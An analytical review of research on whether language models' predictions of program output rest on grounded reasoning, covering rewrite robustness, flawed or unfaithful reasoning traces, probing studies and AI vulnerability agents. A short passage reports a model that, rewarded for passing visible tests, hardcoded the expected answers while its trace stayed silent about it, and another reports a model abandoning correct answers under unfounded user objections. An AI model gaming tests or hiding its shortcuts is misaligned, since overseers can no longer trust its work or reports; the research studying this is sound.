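| GPT-4.1 nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Mistral judges equivalence nearly as well as the leading models but can identify the harmful edit only about half the time. A yes-or-no score can therefore hide a large difference in understanding or a bias towards one answer. GPT-4.1 nano recognised 99% of the non-equivalent pairs but only 12% of the equivalent ones, because it almost always answered "no".

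Without written reasoning, Qwen3-235B named the harmful edit in 43.5% of pairs, and in 18% when there were five edits. With written reasoning, it succeeded in more than 90% of cases, even with five edits.

Rebuilding the full sequence of edits is a less useful test of whether a model understands program behaviour. The model must recover every edit in a valid order, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. The order can matter because a later edit may alter code that an earlier one inserted, but tracking this is partly bookkeeping.

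A near-perfect score on equivalence checking does not show that a model's output predictions are stable. When the model sees both programs, it can recognise that `a > b` and `b < a` mean the same thing without working out what either program returns. To predict an output, it must work through the calculation after seeing only one version.

### What counts as a right answer

The tasks also differ in how much the model has to get right:

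| Task | What a right answer requires | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | one value | run the program |
| Fault localisation | one line or statement | compare it with the planted bug |
| Equivalence checking | yes or no | run the tests |
| Formal specification | a set of statements that are all provable | use a verification tool |
| Vulnerability report | the right verdict and cause | compare it with the known cause, using another model |

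A small effect can grow when a task requires every statement in a document to be right. Suppose a specification has five statements and the model has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently. It will get all five right about 59% of the time. If rewriting the program lowers the chance for each statement to 85%, that figure falls to about 44%, a drop of 15 percentage points.

On a yes-or-no question, a model that answers "no" to nearly everything, as GPT-4.1 nano does, would rarely change its answer, so its stability would mean little.

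### Consequences for security

A vulnerability detector that relies on names or code organisation can miss a flaw after a harmless edit. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, show that this affects recent AI agents working on real software. Each agent received the code of a project with a known flaw and had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one, so the researchers could check success by running the input on both.

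Zhu and colleagues collected common edits from real software projects, such as moving repeated code into a helper function. They applied these edits to the flawed projects, ran each project's tests, and confirmed that the known crashing input still worked. They also tried six standard rewrites. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved these success rates:

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
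| Reformatted | 66.7% |
| Comments removed | 58.3% |
| Dead code inserted | 53.3% |
| Edits from real projects (average of 21) | 36.8% |
| Loops changed to recursion (functions that call themselves) | 31.6% |
| Variables and functions renamed | 23.3% |

Across six combinations of model and agent software, the average fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% after the edits from real projects.

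Unlike most of the studies above, this one included repeated runs on unchanged code. Over as many as nine runs per task, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on the originals stayed between 62% and 65%, while its rate on six of the most harmful edits was consistently about 33 to 35 points lower. Ordinary variation can't explain that difference. However, the percentages suggest that there were only about 20 tasks. Zhu and colleagues also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved in their original form. This excludes flaws that an edit might have made easier to find, so the average fall may overstate the harm.

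*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that certain rewrites improved detection by removing misleading cues. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found little correlation between a detector's accuracy on unmodified code and its robustness to edits.

Zhu and colleagues propose using such edits to slow down attackers who scan software with AI. An attacker could respond by having an agent rewrite the code before looking for flaws. When GPT-5.6 Sol did this and was told which edit to undo, it regained 25.9 points on the standard rewrites but only 3.5 on the edits from real projects. The edits could also hinder the software owners' own scans, and a contributor could use them to hide a flaw.

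If a scan finds no flaws after a programmer has reorganised a file, that is not evidence to the code's owners that an earlier flaw is gone. Scanning several equivalent versions could catch more flaws. A high portfolio score would be useful here, because one crashing input proves that a flaw exists, even if the agent finds nothing in the other versions.

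## How often is a right answer reached by wrong reasoning?

Small open models often reach the right output with a faulty explanation. In a study by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, experts judged the reasoning behind 55% of right answers to be flawed for one such model, Llama 3.2. They found almost no such cases in the strongest models of late 2025. These figures are hard to interpret because the reasoning a model writes down is not always what produced its answer.

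### What the experts found

The experts read every trace that led to a right answer on the original LiveCodeBench programs, about 2,400 traces from nine models, based on the published percentages. They labelled each trace three times, independently and without knowing which model had written it, and then resolved their disagreements. A trace counted as sound if it correctly described which steps of the program run and how the values change on the way to the output. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska call right answers without a sound trace guesses.

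The three middle columns below are percentages of each model's right answers. The last column, calculated from the others, is a percentage of all 479 programs.

| Model | Right answers | Flawed reasoning | Sound at first attempt | Sound after a retry | Right with flawed reasoning, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 38.6% | 55.1% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 21.3% |
| Mistral | 32.6% | 50.0% | 50.0% | no retries | 16.3% |
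| CodeGemma | 33.2% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GraniteCode | 34.9% | 43.1% | 43.1% | 13.8% | 15.0% |
| SemCoder | 48.0% | 16.1% | 83.9% | no retries | 7.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.6% | 10.3% | 81.7% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 50.5% | 3.0% | 95.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.5% | 0.2% | 91.2% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

(GPT-5.2's score is 97.5% here but 97.1% in the paper's results for rewrites.) For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 0.2% is a single answer each.

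Of the four weakest models, Llama 3.2 gives the most correct answers, but its entire lead comes from answers with flawed explanations. If only soundly explained answers count, it gets 17% of programs right, while the other three get between 16% and 20%.

The share of right answers reached by flawed reasoning also depends on how many programs a model can solve properly, since a model that solves most of them has few left to get right by luck. Mistral gave a right answer with sound reasoning for 16% of programs and got about a fifth of the rest right. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the figures were 56% and about 15%. The two models were therefore right almost equally often when their reasoning failed, although Mistral's share of flawed reasoning is five times as high. Qwen3-Coder, by contrast, was right only 3% of the time when its reasoning failed.

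### How a guess succeeds

The function `isAcronym`, the acronym checker from earlier, provides an example:

```python
def isAcronym(words, s):
    return s == "".join([w[0] for w in words])

isAcronym(words=['an', 'apple'], s='a')
```

The first letters of "an" and "apple" join up to "aa". That is not equal to "a", so the function returns `False`.

CodeGemma answered `False`. It explained that every word in the list begins with "a" but that the text also begins with "a", so the function should return `False`. That conclusion doesn't follow, and CodeGemma never joined the words' first letters in its explanation. Mistral, given another solution to the same problem, also answered `False`, claiming that "apple" does not begin with "a".

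This example has only two possible outputs, so a model guessing at random would be right half the time. It could do better without following the code, because the function's name reveals its purpose and a single letter is an unlikely acronym for two words.

Retries make it even easier to guess correctly. On this question, GraniteCode only had to switch from `True` to `False` after learning that it was wrong. Retries help less when more outputs are possible. But if ten values seem equally likely and a model tries a different one each time, it still has a 50% chance of guessing correctly within five rounds.

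### How far to trust the labels

The paper presents GraniteCode's second answer as an example of sound reasoning after feedback, but the explanation gives the first letters of the two words as "an" when they are "aa". Another of the paper's three such examples is from Llama 3.2. The function counts the whole numbers covered by the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, and the correct answer is 7. Llama first answered 8. After feedback that this was wrong, it answered 7, but its explanation listed only six numbers (1, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8).

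Both traces are flawed by Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's definition. If the experts accepted many others like them as sound, the true share of flawed reasoning is higher than the table shows, at least for models that relied on retries. Llama 3.2's share could be the most understated, because 18.9% of its right answers are in the column for sound reasoning after a retry.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how often the labellers agreed before they resolved their differences, so it is hard to know how much judgment the labels involved. The 2025 and 2026 versions of the study allow a partial check, because several of the models seem to have been run again between them. The share of flawed reasoning went from 49.7% to 50.0% for Mistral, 42.3% to 43.1% for GraniteCode, 12.8% to 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 60.9% to 55.1% for Llama 3.2. These models stayed in the same order, so the ranking is probably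 reliable, but the labellers could have been equally lenient in both rounds.

A different problem is that Qwen3-Coder, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 may have been trained on LiveCodeBench. A model that has memorized an output can still write a correct explanation that leads to it, so these models' sound traces are weaker evidence of grounded reasoning than they seem.

A computer can check some of a model's reasoning without human judgment. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked DeepSeek's chat model to predict step by step the outputs of 135 Python programs from CRUXEval and one other set. They extracted 1,257 claims from the traces, such as which branch a program takes or what value a variable holds, and checked them against the program's structure or a recording of it running. None of the 337 claims about structure was wrong. Of the claims about values in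 a particular run, 3.0% were wrong on CRUXEval and 0.4% on the other set. Typical mistakes were miscounting a length or the number of loop passes.

That makes about ten wrong claims, several in traces that ended in the right answer. Even if each was in a different trace, no more than 7% of the traces contained a detected error. The method can miss a skipped step, since there is no claim to check, and the programs were easy for this model. Still, the result supports the Oxford finding that a capable model's reasoning is usually accurate when its answer is right.

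### Did the working produce the answer?

In the published examples, CodeGemma, Mistral, GraniteCode and Llama 3.2 give the answer first and then explain it. A language model writes text in order, so an explanation written after an answer can't have produced it. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder work through the program before answering in their published examples, and they have much lower shares of flawed reasoning. There are too few examples to establish that each model always kept to the same order. If each did, part of the difference in the table comes from when the models explained themselves, and the flawed explanations are little evidence of how the weaker models reached their answers.

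GPT-5.2 also answered before explaining in its published example, the largest-product question described earlier. It answered 80 and then, in an explanation that was better than the answer, calculated that all three numbers multiply to −80.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects what actually determined the answer. Working that comes before the answer can be unfaithful too. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested this on maths problems with small models. They cut each trace off after every step, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is added:

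importance of a step = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it).

In one geometry problem, a sentence about rechecking the problem's set-up made no difference. A very similar sentence about rechecking the coordinates of a point raised the share from about 52% to 94%, because it led the model to a sign error. A reader could not predict this difference from the wording alone. Du and colleagues also trained language models to pick out the important steps from the text, but they did poorly on traces that ended in a right answer. An expert who finds a mistake in such a trace may also be unable to tell whether it mattered.

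However, a step with an importance of zero can still be necessary. Suppose a model always adds the even numbers correctly when it traces the function from earlier. It will reach 6 from any point in its trace, so no single step changes the share, even though the additions produce the answer. Du and colleagues make the same point with an example from logic.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful traces in programming. A small Google model, Gemma3-4B, received rewards for writing programs that passed a set of visible tests. It often wrote a table of the answers those tests expected instead of solving the problem, while its trace contained only general remarks about debugging. Under other training methods, the model mentioned the table in its traces more often but did not necessarily stop using it. Output prediction does not reward a shortcut as directly, but a model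 could still rely on a remembered output or a revealing function name without mentioning it in the trace.

On the other hand, writing out the working clearly helps models predict output. Liu and Gao's model got 88% of the CRUXEval programs right when it answered directly and 98% when it reasoned first. Lam and colleagues found an even larger gain for GPT-4o. Accuracy wouldn't rise if the models already had all the same answers before writing the traces. But this argument applies only to programs that a model can't solve without writing out its working. The trace might make no difference for the 88% or so that Liu and Gao's model can answer directly.

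### Right working, wrong answer

The experts in the Oxford study read only traces that ended in right answers. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) read traces that ended in wrong ones. They gave four reasoning models 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each, then classified the errors by hand. Nearly half of the wrong answers on valid inputs came from calculation errors, such as getting arithmetic wrong or miscounting a list.

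In some cases the model reasoned correctly but misreported the result. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, correctly derived the text "aaayyyaba" but answered "aaayyyaab". The published counts include 116 such errors among 1,424 wrong answers on valid inputs, or about 8%. The share ranged from 5% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 13% for Gemini.

Such errors can be much more common when a user challenges the model. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, May 2026) reports an experiment in which a model answered a question and then faced eight rounds of objections that contained no new evidence. Some objections only expressed doubt, while others suggested a wrong answer or claimed that most people disagreed. When asked where tonsillar tissue is found, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B correctly chose option C. The user replied, "Are you sure?" In its trace, the model went through the options again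 and concluded "The answer is C", but its reply gave D.

To measure how often this happened, Li and colleagues took the first wrong answer after a right one and had a language model identify which option the trace supported. This judge saw neither the question nor the correct answer. They ran Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode, which writes a separate trace before the reply, switched on and off. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for two sets of 700 multiple-choice questions:

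| Question set | Thinking mode | First flips | Trace still right | Trace wrong or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| MT-Consistency | off | 179 | 23 | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 82 | 12 | 70 |

With thinking on, the trace was still right in about half of the flips, compared with 13% to 15% with it off. The percentage rose mainly because thinking removed most of the flips caused by bad reasoning. The number of flips with a right trace also increased, from 23 to 34 on one set and from 12 to 20 on the other. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer, which is a stronger claim than these counts support.

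The mismatch seems to be real. When GPT-4o judged 100 of these traces as a check, it picked the same option in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed in one. Li and colleagues also measured which answer the model would most probably give if it had to choose immediately after its trace. That answer was right in 84% of the cases they tested, so the model usually had the right answer at that point and switched to a wrong one while writing the reply.

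The 50% figure shouldn't be applied to rewritten programs. A rewrite doesn't pressure a model to abandon a right answer, and even in the Oxford study, only wrong answers were challenged. The answer to an output question is also usually the last line of the working, so a mismatch between the two is less likely. This is also true of arithmetic problems, on which Li and colleagues found a right trace in 32% of flips, though there were only 25. The 8% from Abdollahi and colleagues is a better guide because it comes from output prediction without pressure.

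A flip rate can combine two kinds of error. Suppose a model correctly answers 6 for the even-number function on `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, and a researcher then renames a variable. The model might overlook the 4 and answer 2, or it might reach 6 in its trace but write 8 as its answer. Both are losses, but only the first is a failure to follow the renamed program. To separate them, a researcher would have to record the result that the trace reaches as well as the model's answer, which is impossible with direct answering because there is no trace. If misreporting causes about 8% of errors on rewritten programs too, most losses come from faulty reasoning, and the flip rate is only slightly misleading about the cause.

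### The soundest traces and the largest drops

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 have the best reasoning traces in the Oxford study, but also the largest reported drops after a rewrite, of up to 70 points. A model that reaches its answers by following the program should rarely be affected by a rewrite that preserves the program's behaviour. Most of the 70-point drop seems to come from including programs that the rewrite left unchanged, so GPT-5.2's real drop may be small.

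Gemini 3's failures after renaming are still unexplained. The experts found sound reasoning behind 478 of its 479 right answers, but it failed on the renamed versions of about 150 of the same programs. The experts' labels can't explain this, because they don't cover traces for rewritten programs or traces that end in a wrong answer. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska could learn more by reading the traces from those failures, including whether Gemini 3's reasoning went wrong at all.

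## Does a changed answer show that the model lacks grounded reasoning?

One changed answer is weak evidence that a model lacks grounded reasoning, because a model that follows the program can still make a mistake. The pattern across many changed answers can be much more informative. If a model fails mainly after a rewrite removes informative names, it was probably relying on them. If it fails mainly when a rewrite requires more calculation, it may be following the program but making mistakes in the calculation.

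### The argument and its strong version

The argument against grounded reasoning runs as follows:

1. If a model's reasoning is grounded, its answer depends only on what the program does.
2. A behaviour-preserving rewrite does not change what the program does.
3. The model's answer changes after such a rewrite.
4. Therefore, the model's reasoning is not grounded.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

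Orvalho and Kwiatkowska defend a stronger version of this claim. They take their results to show "a fundamental lack of true semantic understanding" and argue that neither larger models nor more training on code will fix it. They attribute it to the absence of formal semantic constraints, meaning that nothing in the model forces its answers to obey the rules of the programming language. They recommend combining language models with formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving what software does. Changed answers alone couldn't establish this stronger claim, because it also specifies a cause and makes a prediction about future models.

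If a single changed answer is enough, premise 3 is true of every model in these studies, but only changes above the noise floor need a special explanation. The premise also applies only to programs where the answer changed. If a rewrite changes a model's answers on 10% of programs, the argument can't show that the model's reasoning was ungrounded on the other 90%.

Premise 2 depends on what we count as "what the program does". The rewrites preserve the output, but many of them change the steps that lead to it. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* defines a program's execution as the final values of its variables together with the trace of steps that produced them. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, define a program's meaning as the collection of all its traces. By that definition, converting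 a `for` loop to a `while` loop changes a program's meaning even though the output is always the same. Renaming a variable changes only the labels in the trace. Converting a loop could therefore well make a program harder for a model that follows it step by step, while renaming a variable is much less likely to.

Premise 1 is the weakest because it assumes that a model with the right procedure always carries it out correctly. A more accurate premise would be that if the reasoning is grounded and the model makes no mistakes, the answer depends only on the program's behaviour. A changed answer then shows only that either the reasoning was not grounded or the model made a mistake.

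### How many changes slips can explain

Suppose a model traces every program in the right way but gets 1% of steps wrong, at random, and any wrong step spoils the output. If ε is the error rate per step, the chance of a right answer after n steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a run of 30 steps, that is

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If we ask this model about the same program twice, its answer will switch between right and wrong with probability 2 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.38, even though it never uses a name or a familiar pattern as a shortcut.

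A rewrite that adds steps makes a changed answer even more likely. If the run grows from 30 steps to 45, accuracy falls from 74% to 64%, and the chance of a flip between the original and the variant is about 43%. The model follows every program by construction, although someone who saw these figures might conclude that it had only learned what programs look like.

Small improvements per step also have large effects. If the model's error rate per step fell from 1% to 0.1%, it would get 97% of the 30-step programs right and look far more stable, without having learned a new way to reason.

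However, the simple slip model can't explain why renaming lowers accuracy, especially on LiveCodeBench, where the names reveal more. Under that model, slips should depend on the length of the run and not on the names, and renaming adds no steps.

Renaming could change the answer of a model that traces the program step by step if the new names made each step harder, for example because placeholders are easy to confuse. Suppose that renaming raises the error rate per step from 1% to 1.2%. Accuracy would fall by about 1 percentage point on a 5-step run and by about 4 points on a 30-step run, so the drop would grow with the length of the run. If the model had instead guessed the output from the function's name, the drop should depend mostly on how strongly that name suggested the output.

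The evidence on length only partly fits the simple model. In the study by Spiess and colleagues, average accuracy fell from 58.5% on runs with at most one decision to 47.5% on runs with four. If each further decision had reduced accuracy by the same proportion, it would have been about 25% or lower by 16 decisions, but it was 45% on runs with 16 to 27. This doesn't clearly refute the simple model, because averaging 14 language models of very different ability flattens the curve: the strong ones keep succeeding after the weak ones have failed.

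Gemini 3 Pro's results are harder to explain with the slip model, which assumes a constant error rate per step. Its error rate on CRUXEval rose from 0.8% to 4.2% when Spiess and colleagues restructured the programs, though the comparison is rough because the two scores cover somewhat different programs. Under the slip model, the restructured runs would need to be more than five times as long to produce this increase, but swapping two branches or operands adds almost nothing to a run. Some steps must have become harder because of how they were written.

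Someone who attributes changed answers to slips can accept this and let the error rate vary with how each step looks. But the more the rate varies, the less the theory predicts. If a model makes many more "slips" whenever a helpful name is missing, that is hard to distinguish from the model relying on the name.

### Programmers depend on names too

Human programmers also find some versions of a program harder than others. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska cite an experiment by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2019), which found that code takes longer to understand when its identifiers (the names in a program) are shorter. Gopstein and colleagues studied small, confusing patterns in code, which they call "atoms of confusion", and found that programmers misjudge code containing these patterns more often than equivalent code without them.

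Programmers read code more slowly when a variable is named `x` instead of `total`, but few people would say this means they don't understand the code. Similarly, worse performance after a rewrite doesn't prove that a model's reasoning is not grounded. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska mention this parallel but don't consider how it affects their argument.

Linguists distinguish competence, which is knowledge of a set of rules, from performance, which is how well someone applies them on a given occasion. A person who knows how to multiply may still get 47 × 86 wrong without paper. We attribute the mistake to performance because the same person usually gets it right with paper and enough time. If better conditions made no difference, we would have no basis for doing so.

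Reasoning step by step makes the stronger models more stable. When GPT-4o wrote out its working, it kept most of the right answers it otherwise lost under combined rewrites. Models trained to reason at length lost very few, though they wrote longer traces for the rewritten programs. Hofmeister and colleagues found something similar in people, who needed more time when names were less helpful. A model that must answer directly can't take more time over a hard program, so a difficulty that slows a person down may make the model wrong instead. This explanation fits Llama 3.1 8B less well, because it lost a larger share of its right answers when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly.

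The comparison between people and models is limited because similar symptoms can have different causes. A person may slow down because they have to remember what `x` stands for, while a model may fail because the rewritten program no longer resembles a contest problem from its training data. The comparison also doesn't remove the need for a model to follow the program. Jin and Rinard point out that studies of novice programmers link tracing code accurately with being able to explain it, and that experts trace programs too, both mentally and with debuggers.

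### Evidence from inside models

Grounding can also be a matter of degree. A model might follow the conditions in a program but guess how many times a loop runs. It might trace short programs and rely on memory for famous ones. To find out how much of the program a model follows, researchers can look for the program's intermediate states in the model's activations, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a particular fact from the activations.

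Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters on programs for a robot in an 8-by-8 grid. The programs used only five commands, such as `move` and `turnRight`, and had no loops or conditions. Each of the 500,000 training examples showed five pairs of starting and final grids, followed by a program that turned each start into its final grid. The trained model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of new tasks. The training text never showed where the robot was between commands.

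While the model wrote a program, a probe used the model's activations to predict the robot's position, its direction, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The probe's combined score reached 79.1%. Over the second half of training, this score and the model's success at writing programs rose closely together.

However, the activations might have recorded only which commands the model had written, and the probe might have learned to work out the robot's position from that record. To check, Jin and Rinard assigned false meanings to the commands, so that `turnRight` moved the robot forward and `move` turned it left. They recalculated where the robot would be and trained a new probe on the same activations. If the activations held only a record of commands, the new probe should have done as well as the original, but it scored only 66.7%.

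This is good evidence that the activations contained some information about the true states. It is also evidence that the probe inferred part of the states itself, because 66.7% is still high. With a more powerful probe, the gap shrank to about 6 points (82.3% against 76.1%). The experiment matters for the strong version because the model had no built-in formal constraints and learned to track some of a program's state just by predicting the next piece of text.

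*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) extends this kind of work to coding agents and also finds representations of programs inside the models. By contrast, *Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that models with similar abilities reconstruct a program's state from patterns in code they have seen, without simulating its execution, and that this fails when code is written in an unfamiliar form. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the discussion offers no experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations.

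In the most relevant successor, *From Brewing into Resolution* (2026), Chen, Guo and colleagues compared pairs of equivalent short Python programs, one with a `for` loop and the other with every pass written out as separate statements. The names were random and every answer was a single digit. At each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, they used a probe to try to read the right answer from the activations. They then copied the activations into a new prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the model's remaining layers produce an answer. If the model still gave the right answer, the activations held it in a form that the model could use.

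The probe usually succeeded at a much earlier layer than the model did. Where both succeeded, the average gap was 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth. In the matched pairs, the probe could first read the right answer at similar depths for the loop and its written-out version. The two versions diverged later, as the model turned this information into a form it could use.

When a rewrite changes a model's answer, the model may already have worked out much of the right one. This weakens the original argument that a wrong answer shows the model never followed the program. The answer is still wrong, however, and a probe can identify one of ten digits more easily than the text and lists in CRUXEval, so probe results on digits may not carry over to that benchmark.

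Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, show why such results need careful interpretation, using a hypothetical model that scores two possible answers, A and B, and picks the one with the higher score. A always scores 0. B scores −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right, so the model always picks A. A probe with access to B's score can identify the right answer every time, but that information never affects the model's choice.

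Ravulapalli and Chadha tested a simpler skill than running a program. Each prompt pairs six items with six tasks, adds distracting text, and asks which task belongs to one of the items. A fully trained model with 1.4 billion parameters got 272 of 400 such questions wrong, but a probe of its activations found the right task in 225 of those 272 cases. In a similar test, pushing the activations towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a push in a random direction. The activations can therefore influence the answer, but they caution that the model may not normally use them in this way.

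### Stability without understanding

An unchanged answer does not show grounded reasoning either. A model can give the same answer before and after a rewrite because it is wrong in the same way both times, or because it has memorised the right output and still recognises the program. A grounded model has to keep its answer when only the text changes, and change it when the right answer changes.

In 2024, Nguyen and colleagues tested language models on edits that preserved a program's behaviour and edits that changed it. One of their examples shows stability without understanding. They negated both conditions in a function that checks whether a number is prime, so that it returned false for every number from 2 upwards. Code Llama still described it as a check for prime numbers. When summarising code, the four models they tested gave similar descriptions whether or not an edit preserved the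 program's behaviour.

In output prediction, the models changed their answers after 36% of behaviour-preserving rewrites, when they shouldn't have. They changed their answers after 47% of edits that altered the program's behaviour, only 11 points more often. For Python programs, DeepSeek-Coder's rates were 47% and 57% respectively.

These figures slightly understate the models' performance. An edit can change a program's behaviour on other inputs without changing its output for the input being tested. For example, removing a condition that is true for that input leaves the correct answer the same, so a perfect model would score below 100% on the second measure.

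Hooda and colleagues used such counterfactual edits earlier, in *Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (2024). They changed a program's control or data flow, for instance by flipping branches, and asked ten models to complete the code. The models often completed the edited programs incorrectly.

Changing the input is a simpler way to require new answers, and researchers can score those answers for correctness. Gemini 3 Pro was right on all ten new inputs for 97% of CRUXEval programs, and renaming barely affected it. Memory of the published answers can't explain this combination.

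### When the rules of the language change

A more demanding test changes the meaning of the programming language itself. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, introduces PLSemanticsBench, a benchmark for this purpose. Its programs use a small language similar to C. The model receives the language's formal rules and a program, and must give the final value of every variable.

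In one condition, the rules swap the meanings of familiar operators, so that `+` subtracts, `-` adds and `<` means "greater than". For example, `7 - 2` is 9. In another, the operators and keywords are replaced by unfamiliar symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script, which are defined only in the rules.

The table gives the percentage of right answers on 162 short programs, adapted by hand from published coding problems. The variable names are random strings, so they offer no hints.

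| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 69 | 3 | 33 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ-32B | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most models could match a formal rule to its plain English description almost perfectly, so they could read the rules. Several still failed to apply the rules when these conflicted with the usual meanings. The table shows results for fine-grained rules, each describing one elementary step. With coarser rules, QwQ-32B scored 71% on swapped meanings instead of 7%, so its failure in the table doesn't show that it couldn't follow new meanings.

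Gemini 2.5 Pro's 98% on hand-written programs with swapped operator meanings is strong evidence of grounded reasoning. It can't have learned from ordinary code that `+` subtracts, so it must have used the rules in the prompt. But it did much worse on 165 randomly generated programs, which had a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the hand-written ones. On these longer programs it scored 69% with the usual meanings and between 26% and 39% with swapped meanings, depending on the format of the rules.

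These results also test the slip model. A third group of programs, which a language model had translated from C++, had a median length of 106 lines and ran for about 180 recorded steps, compared with 20 for the hand-written programs. If Gemini gets 99% right over 20 steps, a constant error rate per step predicts about 91% over 180. It got 94% with the usual meanings. The randomly generated programs ran for only slightly longer, about 190 steps, but accuracy was 69%. The number of steps can't explain that difference. Those programs were much larger and their variables depended on one another in far more complicated ways, so much of the difficulty may lie in finding the parts that matter.

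*LLMs Lean on Priors* also asked models to write out the complete trace, naming every rule they applied and every intermediate state. No model got more than 35% of the traces right, even on the short programs. One wrong label makes a trace wrong without affecting the output, so these low scores don't mean most of the correct outputs were guesses.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters on a simpler task, in which they decided whether a program was valid and, if not, which rule it broke. Some tests swapped the meanings of operators. When `*` means division, for example, `3 * 0` is an error. On the hand-written programs, DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B's accuracy fell from 98% with the usual meanings to 71% with swapped ones. The habit of reading symbols in the usual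 way therefore still affected its answers, even though the task did not require tracking a long run. Some errors were only clerical, though. In one case, the model correctly identified a division by zero in a remainder operation but cited the wrong rule number.

Success on these tests is stronger evidence about a model's reasoning than failure is. A model that applies unfamiliar rules correctly must be reasoning from the rules, at least in part, but one that fails may still follow ordinary Python perfectly well. Similarly, most people who can add would make mistakes if they had to read every plus sign as a minus.

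### What each pattern favours

The same flip rate can support different explanations, depending on what else changes with it:

| Pattern | Explanation it favours | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming causes losses, mostly where the old names were informative | The model uses names as cues | Confusing new names may also make each step harder |
| Losses grow with the amount of calculation, and renaming has little effect | The model follows the program but makes slips | Longer programs also look less familiar |
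| Flips are no more common than when the same program is repeated | Ordinary variation between answers | The model may be guessing both times |
| Answers survive rewrites but don't change when the right answer does | Memory or a fixed habit | Some edits leave the output for a given input unchanged |
| Answers survive rewrites and change correctly with the input or the rules | Grounded reasoning | The model may still fail on larger programs |

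Most models are better described as partly grounded than as fully grounded or ungrounded. Those in Lam and colleagues' study, for example, lost accuracy both when informative names were removed and when dead code gave them more to process.

### Will larger models and more training help?

The evidence so far is against the strong version, which predicts that larger models with more training will remain unstable. In Chua and colleagues' tests, only 2.9% of GPT-5's answer pairs were inconsistent, far fewer than for any other model, and Gemini 3 Pro lost at most 3.5 points on rewritten CRUXEval programs. OpenAI and Google don't disclose exactly how they trained these models, so we can't credit the improvement to size alone. Their training may have included many records of programs running, but if that is what helped, more training of the right kind does reduce instability.

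GPT-5 was also about as consistent as its accuracy would lead us to expect. This fits better with the idea that unstable answers are mostly ordinary mistakes, which become rarer as models improve, than with the idea that instability is a separate defect that training can't fix. Such a defect should remain as accuracy rises, so GPT-5 should have been less consistent than its accuracy predicted.

Defenders of the strong version could fairly object that CRUXEval programs are short. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 73% of the randomly generated programs right, even without extra rules in the prompt. Models whose predictions are now stable on short programs may still be unstable on larger ones. But current models' failures on larger programs are not evidence that future models will fail on them too. The best remaining evidence for the strong version in the Oxford study is Gemini 3's unexplained drop after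 renaming.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska are right that a language model's prediction comes with no formal guarantee, but neither does a programmer's. Whether someone needs a proof depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do, and that would be true even if the model's reasoning were fully grounded.
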